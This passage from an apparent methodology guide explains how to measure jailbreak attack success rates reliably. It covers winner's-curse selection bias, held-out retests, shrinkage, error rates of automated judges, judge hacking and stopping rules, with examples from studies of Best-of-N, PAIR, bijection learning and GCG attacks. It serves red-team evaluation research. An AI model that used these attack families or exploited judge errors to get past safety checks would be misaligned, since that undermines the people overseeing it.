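Comparing the best scores of two methods can produce a false ranking if one method got more tries. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems whose candidate prompts all had the same true accuracy on a 500-question test. The best score exceeded the true accuracy by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and 4.0 points with 50. A system with 50 candidates beat an equally good one with 3 in 94% of trials. A researcher who tries 50 versions of a new attack and 3 versions of an older one gives the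 new attack the same advantage.

### An attack kept because it worked once

An attack that succeeded on its only attempt has a measured success rate of 100%. Suppose the true rates of candidate attacks follow the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution used earlier to describe goals, so the average candidate succeeds 9% of the time. If the tester tries each candidate once and keeps those that worked, she keeps candidates in proportion to their success probability p. Their average success rate on retest is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, which for a Beta distribution is

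(α + 1)/(α + β + 1) = 1.4/5.4

or about 26%. Keeping the successes nearly tripled the average rate, from 9% to 26%, but about three in four retests will still fail. A candidate that succeeded on both of two attempts would succeed on retest 37.5% of the time. If a prompt failed nine times before succeeding on the tenth attempt, the expected rate is only 1.4/14.4, or about 10%.

The kept candidates' success rate on retests depends on how much the candidates differ. If all candidates had a success probability of 0.09, the kept ones would succeed on 9% of retests, but if each candidate either always worked or never did, the kept ones would succeed every time.

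Measured retest rates are also far below 100%. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) retested prompts that had produced a harmful response, sending each one 100 more times. At a temperature of 1, they succeeded on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rates ranged from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet.

Lowering the temperature to 0 made the text prompts somewhat more reliable, but it is unclear by how much. A table caption gives the averages as 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, but the six models listed in the table average 29% and 33%. At temperature 0, prompts tended to either work or fail nearly every time.

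*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* concludes that the attack exploits randomness in the system instead of finding reliably harmful patterns. The low retest rates support the claim about randomness, but they don't show that the successful prompts were no better than others. Showing that would require the success rate of prompts that weren't selected because they had worked.

A retest also has to use the settings that the claim is about. Monteuuis and colleagues distinguish the temperature used to create an attack from the temperature used to evaluate it, and complain that most papers neither fix nor report temperature. If an attack was selected at one temperature and retested at another, its success rate may change because of the temperature rather than the selection.

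### Best overall, best for each goal, and average

A claim about "the best attack" can refer to one attack used on every goal, or to a different attack for each goal. Papers also compare the best attack from one family with the average attack from another. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, provide data that show how much the choice matters. They tested nine fixed attacks on 100 harmful requests and estimated the chance that one response would be harmful. The results for the model Gemma 4 were:

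| Report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack | Average over all attacks and goals | 23% |
| Best attack overall | Average each attack over goals, then take the highest | 63% |
| Best attack for each goal | Choose an attack for each goal, then average over goals | 88% |

Zhou and Wang chose the attack for each request using one set of responses and measured its success on another, so lucky responses do not inflate the 88%. That figure is the success rate for an attacker who has already learned which attack suits each request, while 63% is the rate for one who uses the same attack every time.

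Mixing these reports can make a new method look better than it is. Zhou and Wang also built a search that wrote new prompts and kept one of eleven for each request. It scored 79%, which they compare with the best fixed attack's 63%. But their search chose separately for each request, so the fairer comparison is with the 88% from choosing the best fixed attack for each request. They acknowledge that beating every fixed attack would not show that their search is better than choosing among them this way.

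Choosing the best attack separately for each goal also makes the winner's curse worse, because each choice rests on fewer attempts. Suppose each of the tester's 50 identical attacks succeeds 20% of the time on every goal. If she makes ten attempts on every goal with each attack, the best attack on a goal will score about 51% on average. If she makes only one attempt on every goal with each attack, she can report that nearly 100% of goals were broken by at least one of 50 attempts, but the attack she picks for each goal will still work only 20% of the time when she sends it again.

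#### Results across configurations

Many attacks have settings that a tester can vary, such as the number of rounds or the wording of a template. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report results for all the configurations they tested. They propose two measures. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is

(best rate − mean rate)/best rate

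taken over the tested configurations. It is zero if all configurations do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. *Union Coverage* is the share of goals that at least one configuration broke.

Maple and colleagues calculated both measures for two attack families, using 100 harmful requests. They tested nine configurations of PAIR (three templates, each with one, two or three rounds) and 36 configurations of bijection learning.

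| Attack and target | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

These figures are much more informative than the best rate alone, but both measures depend on which configurations the tester includes. For PAIR, much of the variation comes from the number of rounds, and more rounds mean a larger budget. If the comparison includes only the three-round runs, VSM falls from 0.425 to 0.145 on Mistral-7B and from 0.312 to 0.11 on Qwen3-0.6B.

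Bijection learning writes requests in a letter code, and one of its settings is the number of letters left unchanged. The best configuration on Mistral-7B left all 26 unchanged, so by the paper's definition it used no code. Together, the six configurations that did this broke 95% of the goals. The 81% and most of the Union Coverage therefore seem to show how readily Mistral-7B answers uncoded requests, and provide little evidence about the code.

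VSM does not separate luck from real differences either. In the example with 50 identical attacks, the best score is 39% and the mean is 20%, which gives a VSM of about 0.49. Luck accounts for less of the results from Maple and colleagues, because they used 100 goals per configuration and the rates differ widely.

Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between the best configuration and Union Coverage as evidence that different configurations break different goals. Some of the gap must come from the extra attempts. If the three PAIR templates had succeeded independently and all goals had been equally hard, three rounds with each would have broken 93% of goals on Mistral-7B and 96% on Qwen3-0.6B. The actual figures were slightly lower, at 88% and 93%. Running the best template three times might have done as well, but the paper does not report that comparison.

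Nguyen and colleagues found that attack rankings can change with the evaluation procedure, so a report that names a best attack should describe the procedure used to compare the attacks.

### Retest the winner

The simplest correction is a *held-out retest*. The tester chooses one attack, stops changing it, and measures it again on data she didn't use to choose it. In the 50-candidate example, 100 new attempts would give a success rate of about 20%, with a standard error of 4 points. They would add only 8% to the 1,250 attempts she has already made. She should publish the score from the new attempts alone, even if it is disappointing.

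If a researcher retests several finalist attacks and publishes only the best result, some of the winner's curse returns. With five finalists that all have a true success rate of 20%, each tested on 100 new goals, the best result will be about 25% on average. The researcher could instead report all five results, or choose one finalist and measure it a third time.

The retest needs new goals if the claim is about new goals. Suppose the 50 attacks are completely reliable, but each works on only 20% of all possible goals. On a random set of 25 goals, the best attack again breaks about 39%. Sending the same prompts again will reproduce the 39% exactly, because the attack happened to suit those goals, while testing the attack on new goals would give about 20%. New responses to the old goals are enough if the claim covers only those goals, as with the bank's ten prohibited actions.

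Searches that repeatedly revise an attack and test it on the same goals need new goals even more. Hu and Tang measured how much this reuse inflates scores in prompt optimisation, where a system revises its instructions to answer more questions correctly. When the system reused 16 questions to judge its revisions, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. When GEPA, another prompt optimiser, used 16 questions to select instructions for classifying banking queries, its score on those questions rose by 18.8 points, but its accuracy on unused questions rose by only 1.2.

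A small retest can remove the average bias but still give an imprecise result. Hu and Tang scored the starting and the latest instructions on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. The typical error in the reported improvement fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as a typical improvement. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

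Holding back data reduces bias in the reported success rate but may not improve the search. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a revision on half of the questions and keeping it only if it beat the old version on the other half, but the final instructions were no better than those from the ordinary search. A red-team tester can therefore use all the selection goals in the search and save a separate set for the final measurement.

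### Correct the score without a retest

#### Shrink it toward the mean

When a retest isn't possible, the tester can move the winner's score toward the average score of all candidates. This is called *shrinkage*. The estimate is

mean + h × (score − mean), where h = s²/(s² + e²)

and s and e are the true spread and the noise, as before. If the candidates differ only by luck, h is zero and the best estimate for every attack is the mean. If there is almost no noise, h is close to 1 and the score barely changes.

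She can estimate s from the scores themselves. The variance of the scores is about s² + e², and e² is roughly p(1 − p)/n. In the 50-candidate example, e is 8 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, chance explains all the variation and she should shrink the winner's 39% to 20%. If their standard deviation is 11.3 points, the variance is twice what chance would produce, so h is 0.5 and she should shrink a winning score of 45% to 32.5%.

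The 26% retest rate for an attack that worked once is also a shrinkage estimate. If true success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the estimated rate for an attack with c successes in n attempts is (c + α)/(n + α + β).

In one check on prompt revisions, Hu and Tang found that with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinkage, which moves the winner's score toward the mean, reduced this error to within 0.6 points. Over complete searches, shrinkage nearly eliminated the average error but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings, partly because all candidates faced the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score is too high, and so is the mean.

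Shrinkage also requires the scores of the failed candidates. A reader who sees only the winner can't estimate the mean or the spread. The method may shrink too much when one attack is truly exceptional, because a bell curve makes such attacks seem less likely than they are.

#### Allow for the choice of winner

*Inference on Winners*, by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey (2024), presents another approach, with estimates and confidence intervals that account for the option having been chosen for its high score. In the simplest case, where errors are independent and normally distributed, the method uses the runner-up's score as a cutoff that the winner's score had to exceed. It then finds the true rate for which the observed score would be the median of all scores above that cutoff.

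Suppose the winner scores 40%, the runner-up scores 36% and each score has a standard error of 8 points. The corrected estimate is about 31%. If the runner-up scores only 28%, the corrected estimate is about 39%, because the winner is much less likely to have won by luck.

The intervals can be very wide when the top attacks have similar success rates. If the runner-up's rate is 36%, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 54%, compared with an ordinary interval of 24% to 56%. The paper also describes a combined method that can give shorter intervals if they only have to be right on average over the possible winners. A tester who can still send messages to the target will usually find it easier and more informative to run 100 more attempts.

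### Split the goals repeatedly

Splitting the goals once into selection goals and test goals wastes data, and the result depends on which goals fall into each half. Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, which averages over many splits. They developed it for prompt tuning, in which a researcher tries many instructions to improve a model's answers.

SIREN starts when the search has finished. The tester freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on test questions that the search did not use. She then repeats the following steps, ten times in the main experiments:

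1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Use the scores on the first half to give each candidate a weight.
3. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half.

The final estimate is the average over all splits. A bootstrap that randomly reweights the questions gives the confidence interval. The splits reuse one table of scores, so they require no new model responses.

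Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models and two tuning methods. On average, its estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of a reference value for each combination of subject and tuning method. The best candidate's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the same reference.

The difference of 1 to 3 points seems to come mostly from measuring different things, so it isn't an estimate of the winner's curse. The reference is the expected score of SIREN's weighted mixture, whereas the best score is meant to estimate the performance of one candidate. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new data, the mean error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Their simulation with identical candidates is better evidence of the winner's curse, because every candidate had the same true score. SIREN's average error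 there was at most 0.3 points, while the best score was up to 4.0 points too high.

#### What carries over to attacks

Zhang and colleagues did not test SIREN on attacks, but the basic idea of choosing on some data and measuring on the rest applies directly. The attacks are the candidates and the goals are the questions. The tester should keep all attempts on one goal in the same half of the data. Otherwise, an attack chosen for its success on a goal will be measured on that same goal.

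SIREN's default weights are a poor match for security testing. A candidate attack with score x, between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to e^x, so an attack that scores 40% gets only 22% more weight than one that scores 20%. If one attack works 80% of the time and 49 others each work 5% of the time, SIREN with its default weights would report about 8%, even though an attacker could use the 80% attack.

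The tester can instead choose the single best attack in the first half of each split and record its score in the second half. This gives an unbiased estimate of how well an attack chosen this way performs. The estimate will usually be slightly low for the attack chosen with all the goals, because choosing with half as many goals is less accurate. The chosen attack may also differ between splits, so the estimate describes the method of choosing rather than a particular attack. To make a claim about a particular attack, she needs to retest it.

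This change makes the intervals less reliable. SIREN's guarantee requires weights that vary smoothly with the scores, and choosing a single winner makes them change abruptly. In simulations with two candidates of similar quality, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so as little as 89.8% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the frozen shortlist, so it does not cover how the results would vary if the tester ran the whole search again. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended adaptive search to future work.

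### Two designs from adversarial testing

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 384 attacks. They measured each attack's success rate by sending it 50 times to an application that also ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier attempts. Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, while others succeeded much more often. A single attempt per attack would have given about the same average success rate, but could not have shown whether an attack that succeeded was reliable or lucky.

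Repeating each attack reduces the noise but doesn't remove the winner's curse. If all 384 attacks had a true success rate of 20% and each were tried 50 times, the best would still score about 38%. The tester would need to send the chosen attack again to measure its rate.

Freenor and colleagues then used the results to improve the instructions that produced the attacks. They wrote ten additions and kept the one whose attacks had the highest average success rate. They measured the improvement with the same results they used to choose the addition, so the reported improvement is probably somewhat too large. If they tested each version with 384 attacks, the excess can be at most about 4 points. They also picked the best of ten for a simpler method that learned from single attempts, so the comparison between the two methods is fairer than the before-and-after comparison.

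Zhou and Wang went further by dividing the responses into three separate samples. They used the first to select the attack for each request. They used the second to identify which opening words tended to lead to harmful answers, so that a defence could make the model less likely to begin with them. They used the third to measure the result. For each possible opening, the first two samples had 16 responses each and the third had the rest, up to 68. They repeated the random division 20 times.

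The defence needs its own sample because it can also benefit from luck. If it used the responses on which it is later evaluated, it would steer the model away from openings that happened to produce harmful answers in that sample, and would look more effective than it is. If the attacker and the defence shared a sample, both would adapt to the same chance results.

With this design, Zhou and Wang showed that the best attack depends on the defence. On Gemma 3, they first chose, for each request, the attack that worked best without the defence. The chance of a harmful response was 97% without the defence and 57% with it. When they instead chose attacks by their expected success against the defence, the figures were 91% and 87%. A tester who picks the strongest attack on an undefended system could therefore greatly underestimate the risk that remains after the defence is added.

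Selection from small samples sometimes made results worse. Against the defended Qwen 3.8, choosing for success against the defence should have worked better than the ordinary choice. With only 4 responses per opening to choose from, it produced harmful responses 1.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the ordinary choice. It did better only with 16 responses, at 4.4% compared with 3.7%. This failure would have been hard to see without a separate evaluation sample.

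All three samples used the same 100 requests, so the results don't show which attacks would work best on new requests, as Zhou and Wang acknowledge. To show that, they would have to split the requests as well as the responses.

### The attacker will use the best attack too

A real attacker will also pick the attack that scored best, but will then succeed only at that attack's true rate. Anyone who adopts the 39% attack from the first example will succeed on about 20% of attempts. An attacker who tests the candidates more thoroughly may find a better one, if one exists, but still gets only that attack's true rate. A tester who wants to describe this attacker should publish the best attack's held-out rate, rather than its original score or the average over all 50.

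Luck does help an attacker who can try all 50 attacks on the same goal and needs only one success. For that attacker, the right measure is the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds, including by luck.

The winner's curse is a bad way to set a safety margin, though some testers might prefer the higher score because the attacks they tried are unlikely to be the best that exist. In the 50-candidate example, it adds 19 points when the tester uses 25 goals per attack and 5 points when she uses 400, although the danger from untested attacks is the same in both cases. If she publishes a held-out rate with the number and kinds of attacks she tried, readers can decide how much to allow for attacks she missed.

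## Check the judge when many responses are scored

A judge that is right about nearly every response can still be wrong about most of the goals that a search seems to break. Two error rates describe its mistakes. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful responses that it counts as successes, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. Suppose no attempt ever succeeds and the judge's mistakes are independent. The chance that a goal looks broken after k responses is then

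1 − (1 − FPR)^k

| FPR | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column uses the number of responses per goal in Generation Exploitation. If the judge has a 1% false-positive rate, a search of that size would appear to succeed on 98% of goals even if the system never failed.

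A judge's mistakes tend to cluster on certain goals, which slows this growth. If the 1% average came from a 10% false-positive rate on a tenth of the goals and none on the rest, only about 10% of goals would look broken after 100 responses.

But the average error rate may also be much higher than 1%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports that its judge, an ensemble of evaluators, wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses to jailbreak prompts and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. This ensemble had the best balance of errors among those tested, and its designers had accepted more false alarms to reduce misses. If errors were independent, that false-positive rate would make 91% of goals look broken after five safe responses.

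### How many flagged responses are real

Suppose a tester collects 100 responses on each of 100 goals, and each response has a 0.1% chance of being a real success. Her judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the 10,000 responses, about 10 are real successes, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 failures. Only 9 of the 109 flagged responses, or about 8%, are real. This share is the judge's *precision*:

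precision = TPR × p/(TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If half of all responses were real successes, the same judge would have a precision of 99%. Precision falls as a system becomes harder to break, so precision measured on an easily broken model is a poor estimate of precision on a more robust one. In the example, 67% of goals have at least one flagged response, but only 9.5% have a real success.

### The same attacks under three judges

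Nguyen and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged requests in three ways, and their results show how much judges can differ when a model answers many times. The first judge, keyword matching, counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, applied to the answer that a separate scoring model chose. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, using the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a method that checks for refusal and rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The table also gives their results for attacks that translated requests into languages with little training data.

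| Judge | One answer, unchanged request | 100 answers, unchanged request | Translation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% | 2.7% |

The three judges agreed completely when each request had one answer, but differed by up to 50 percentage points when each had 100. Small differences per answer can produce such a gap. If keyword matching flagged 5% of answers to every request, it would count over 99% of requests as broken after 100 answers, yet one round of 50 answers would contain no flags about 8% of the time. Some answers without refusal phrases were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

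The informal check by hand put the rate at about 42%, but this is only weak evidence that Qwen3-30B was nearly right, because the reviewer relied on personal judgement without fixed criteria. The scoring instructions also favoured false positives by telling Qwen3-30B to choose the higher score when unsure. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate its scores against independent labels, and they ran this experiment once, on one small model.

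The translation attacks had only four chances per request, so repetition can't explain much of their 93-point gap. The percentages cover 50 requests on each of three models, with 144, 94 and 4 successes out of 150. On Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 final responses that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal phrase but gave no help. Translation therefore ranked first of eight attacks under keyword matching and last under Qwen3-30B.

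Qwen3-30B was not stricter on every attack. For DeepInception, which uses a fictional story, it counted 56 successes out of 150, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement does not show which judge is wrong, since two judges may define success differently.

### Correct the rate for a single attempt

When the rate counts single attempts, a tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct it. If the true success rate is p, the judge will on average report TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

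p = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, an observed rate of 20% is corrected to 21%, because the judge misses more successes than it falsely reports. In the example with rare successes, the observed rate of 1.089% is corrected to 0.1%.

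The tester has to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which responses to label. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a pass mark. To check whether the true rate is below 5%, a tester using the judge above would compare the observed rate with 5.45%.

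Measuring rare successes requires a very large calibration set. If people label 500 responses as failures and the judge wrongly flags five of them as successes, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the true false-positive rate were 0.6%, the observed 1.089% would imply a success rate of about 0.55%, but if it were 1.4%, the corrected success rate would be negative.

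Such impossible results occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product recommendations, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because one of the error rates was estimated from only three labels. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is also unstable when the two error rates are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number. The correction also can't recover failures when the judge reports none. In one batch of customer-service conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge found no defects, but people confirmed 23.

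*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a different estimator, which doesn't divide by the difference between the error rates. In the simplest version, the tester labels a random sample of the target's own responses, then takes the success rate from those labels and adds the judge's rate on all responses minus its rate on the sample. If the human labels give a 12% success rate on the sample, and the judge's rate is 20% on the sample and 22% on all responses, the estimate is 12 + (22 − 20), or 14%.

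#### Error rates differ between targets and attacks

A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those numbers imply that the judge has a true-positive rate of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

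Published results may already contain this kind of error. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests of one attack in which a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. The ranking of the two models depended on the judge. A tester who reuses one calibration set for several systems assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on all of them. She can check this assumption by labelling some responses from each combination of system and attack.

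### Why the correction fails after taking the best response

The formula does not work on a rate that counts a goal as broken if any of its responses passes the judge. In the example with 100 responses per goal, the observed rate is 67% and the true one is 9.5%. Putting 67% into the formula with the judge's per-response error rates gives about 74%, which is even further from the true rate.

The formula subtracts a per-response false-positive rate of 1%, but the chance of at least one false positive among 100 failures is 63%. The true-positive rate changes too, because a goal whose only real success the judge misses can still be flagged if the judge wrongly marks another response as a success. *Catching One in Five* identifies a similar mismatch in its own analysis, where the available error rate and the observed rate were calculated over different units.

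In principle, the tester could measure the judge's error rates for whole goals, but people would have to read all 100 responses on enough goals to estimate how often the judge flags a goal that was never broken. In the example, the judge would flag about 63% of unbroken goals and 97% of broken ones. Even if she knew both rates exactly, the corrected rate from a test of 100 goals would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, larger than the true rate of 9.5%. She would also have to measure the judge's rates again for any other number of responses per goal.

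Correcting for judge errors at the level of attempts works for the mean success rate of one attempt, provided the tester scores a fixed number of responses on every goal. It does not directly give ASR@k, which depends on how success probabilities vary across goals. The tester could include the judge's error rates in a statistical model of that variation, but the flags alone can hardly distinguish an impossible goal from one with p = 0.001. In 100 responses, the impossible goal would produce 1.00 flags on average and the other would produce 1.09.

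### Re-examine the successes that decide the result

Having people read the flagged responses is usually better. In the example, the judge flagged about 109 of the 10,000 responses. A reviewer reads the flagged responses for each goal until she confirms a real success or reaches the end. If she makes no mistakes, she confirms a success on 8.6% of goals, close to the true 9.5%. The gap comes from successes the judge missed. A random sample of unflagged responses probably wouldn't include any of them, since only about one in 10,000 unflagged responses is a real success.

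Reviewers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human labels with known error rates need the same correction as a judge's. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the false flags, the reported share of broken goals rises from 8.6% to about 13%. Having a second reviewer check each confirmed success would be worth the effort here, because there are only a few of them.

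A second automated judge is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A StrongREJECT judge, here a model trained for the task, scored the responses, and people labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. Four other judges then scored a sample of these, half of which were really harmful, and their average accuracy was only slightly above 50%.

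The title is too broad a claim about judges in general, because the sample contained only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. It therefore had few of the obvious refusals that most judges recognise easily. But the sample does show that other judges are poor at checking StrongREJECT's positives. Using several judges didn't solve the problem. One judge was right on 54% of responses overall but on only 17% of those that all the others got wrong.

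Asking one judge repeatedly has the same weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies systems that generate several answers and check them, notes that a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again. A majority vote can even reduce precision if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

#### Judge precision on responses found by a search

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives contradictory figures for how many flagged responses were actually harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful responses, labeled 78%, and 5,205 harmless ones, labeled 22%. The counts imply a precision of 22%, which fits the paper's statement that responses most often received the most harmless rating. The labels measured compliance, so a wrong or useless answer could still count as harmful, and a stricter definition of success would lower the precision further.

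Beyer and colleagues found higher precision when two people graded 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The flag was correct for 59% of responses from attacks scored on a single response, and for 54% of those from searches where only one of many responses was flagged. Their mix of attacks was different, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge far more chances to make a mistake.

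The two papers also correct the success rate differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies it by the judge's precision, which in one comparison moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. This correction is right if one flagged response decides each goal. If a goal has several flagged responses, the corrected rate is too low, because only one of them has to be a real success. In the running example, the method estimates that 5.5% of goals were broken, when 9.5% actually were.

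Beyer and colleagues instead estimate the chance that at least one flagged response is a real success. For GCG on the small model Gemma 3 1B, this reduced the success rate with 50 responses only from 73% to 70%. The corrected rate may still be too high, because the calculation appears to treat the judge's errors as independent. With a precision of 54%, at least one of four flagged responses would be a real success 96% of the time if the errors were independent, but none would be if all four repeated the same mistake. The corrected single-response rates in their table are also hard to reconcile with the measured precision. They are about a fifth lower than the uncorrected rates, whereas a precision of 59% would make them about two-fifths lower.

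### When one judge guides the search and scores the result

A search can exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes two ways this happens. In *implicit judge hacking*, an attack collects so many responses that the judge eventually flags a harmless one as harmful. In *explicit judge hacking*, the attack uses the judge's scores to revise its prompts, so it may learn to produce responses that the judge misclassifies.

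When a search explicitly uses the judge's scores, the correction for single attempts also becomes unreliable. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary responses will be too low if the search has moved towards responses that the judge gets wrong, so the calibration set has to come from the search. A held-out retest with the same judge doesn't solve this, because the selected prompt can lead the judge to make the same mistake on new responses.

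Nguyen and colleagues disclose that in their test of PAIR, Qwen3-30B both judged the intermediate responses and scored the final ones. This did not obviously inflate the result, since PAIR succeeded on 21% of request and model combinations according to Qwen3-30B, compared with 46% according to the classifier. But without human labels, nobody can tell how many of the 21% were real successes.

Beyer and colleagues tested this more directly, using a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores. They first used a different judge to guide the attack and StrongREJECT to score it, then used StrongREJECT for both. The results were similar, and further optimisation did little to make the non-refusals more harmful in either case. This suggests explicit judge hacking was limited in that experiment, but an attack that optimises more effectively could behave differently.

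A second model does not make the final score independent if both models learned from similar data. In Generation Exploitation, the scoring model and the judge had the same type of training on different samples from one source. That similarity may be why Chouldechova and colleagues saw only a modest rise when the judge both selected the responses and gave the final score, so the small difference doesn't show that either model was accurate.

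#### Stopping on a false positive

A search that stops on false alarms can make the reported rate too low, as in the earlier example of a fast scorer and a stricter judge. In the running example, a reviewer who sees only the first flagged response on each goal confirms a success on 5.5% of goals. If every search ran to 100 responses and she checked every flag, she would confirm a success on 8.6%.

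A larger budget barely helps a search that stops this way. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the chance that the selected answer is correct equals the chance that the judge accepts any answer, multiplied by the judge's precision. As the number of answers grows, the first factor approaches 1, so precision sets the limit. With 1,000 responses allowed per goal, 63% of goals would have a real success if the search ran to the end, but the reviewer would still confirm a success for only about 8%.

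The tester can avoid this loss by running the final check during the search. When the first judge flags a response, the stricter judge or a person examines it immediately, and the search continues if the flag was false. If immediate review is impractical, the tester can run the search to its full budget and save every response for later review. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. Someone still has to check them, because at a 1% false-positive rate, 392 harmless responses would produce about four flags.

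## Decide when to end the testing and what an empty search shows

A tester can stop searching on each goal at the first success and still report the share of goals broken. But if she decides when to end the whole test based on the results so far, that decision can distort any rate.

Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of attempts succeed against her system. She makes each attempt on a new, randomly chosen goal, recalculates the usual 95% upper limit after every attempt, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%. That happens after 59 attempts with no successes, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three or 181 with four. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the probability of a result at least that good is just under 5% at each of these points taken alone. But she stops at whichever comes first, so by attempt 181 she has had five chances to wrongly claim a rate below 5%, and the probability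 that she has done so is about 12%. With no cap on the number of attempts, she would be certain to make the false claim eventually.

The same thing happens when a researcher wants to show that one attack beats another. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) illustrates this with 20,000 simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect. The simulated researcher compared the two groups after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped at the first statistically significant difference. This produced a false finding in 37.6% of trials, and about half of those came within the first ten checks. A single test at the end produced a false finding in 5.1%.

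Stopping early is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the results, such as the end of a contract.

### Fix the budget or allow for looking

A tester who fixes the number of goals and attempts in advance, and keeps to it, can use ordinary confidence intervals. She may watch the results arrive as long as they don't affect when she stops. If she wants a few chances to stop early, she can plan them as clinical trials do, with a schedule of looks fixed beforehand and a stricter threshold at each look.

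If she can't commit to a plan, she can use a *confidence sequence*, which gives a new interval after every attempt and guarantees that

P(the true rate lies inside every interval, from the first attempt onwards) ≥ 95%

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has guaranteed coverage only at a single sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true success rate. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove that this guarantee is equivalent to having at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the true rate whenever the tester stops, even if she chose that moment by looking at the results.

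One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a bet. To test whether the success rate could be u or higher, the tester starts with one unit of money. After each attempt she multiplies it by

1 + λ(u − x)

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is u or more, she never gains on average, whenever she stops. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that her money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, she can reject every rate of u or more, however often she looked.

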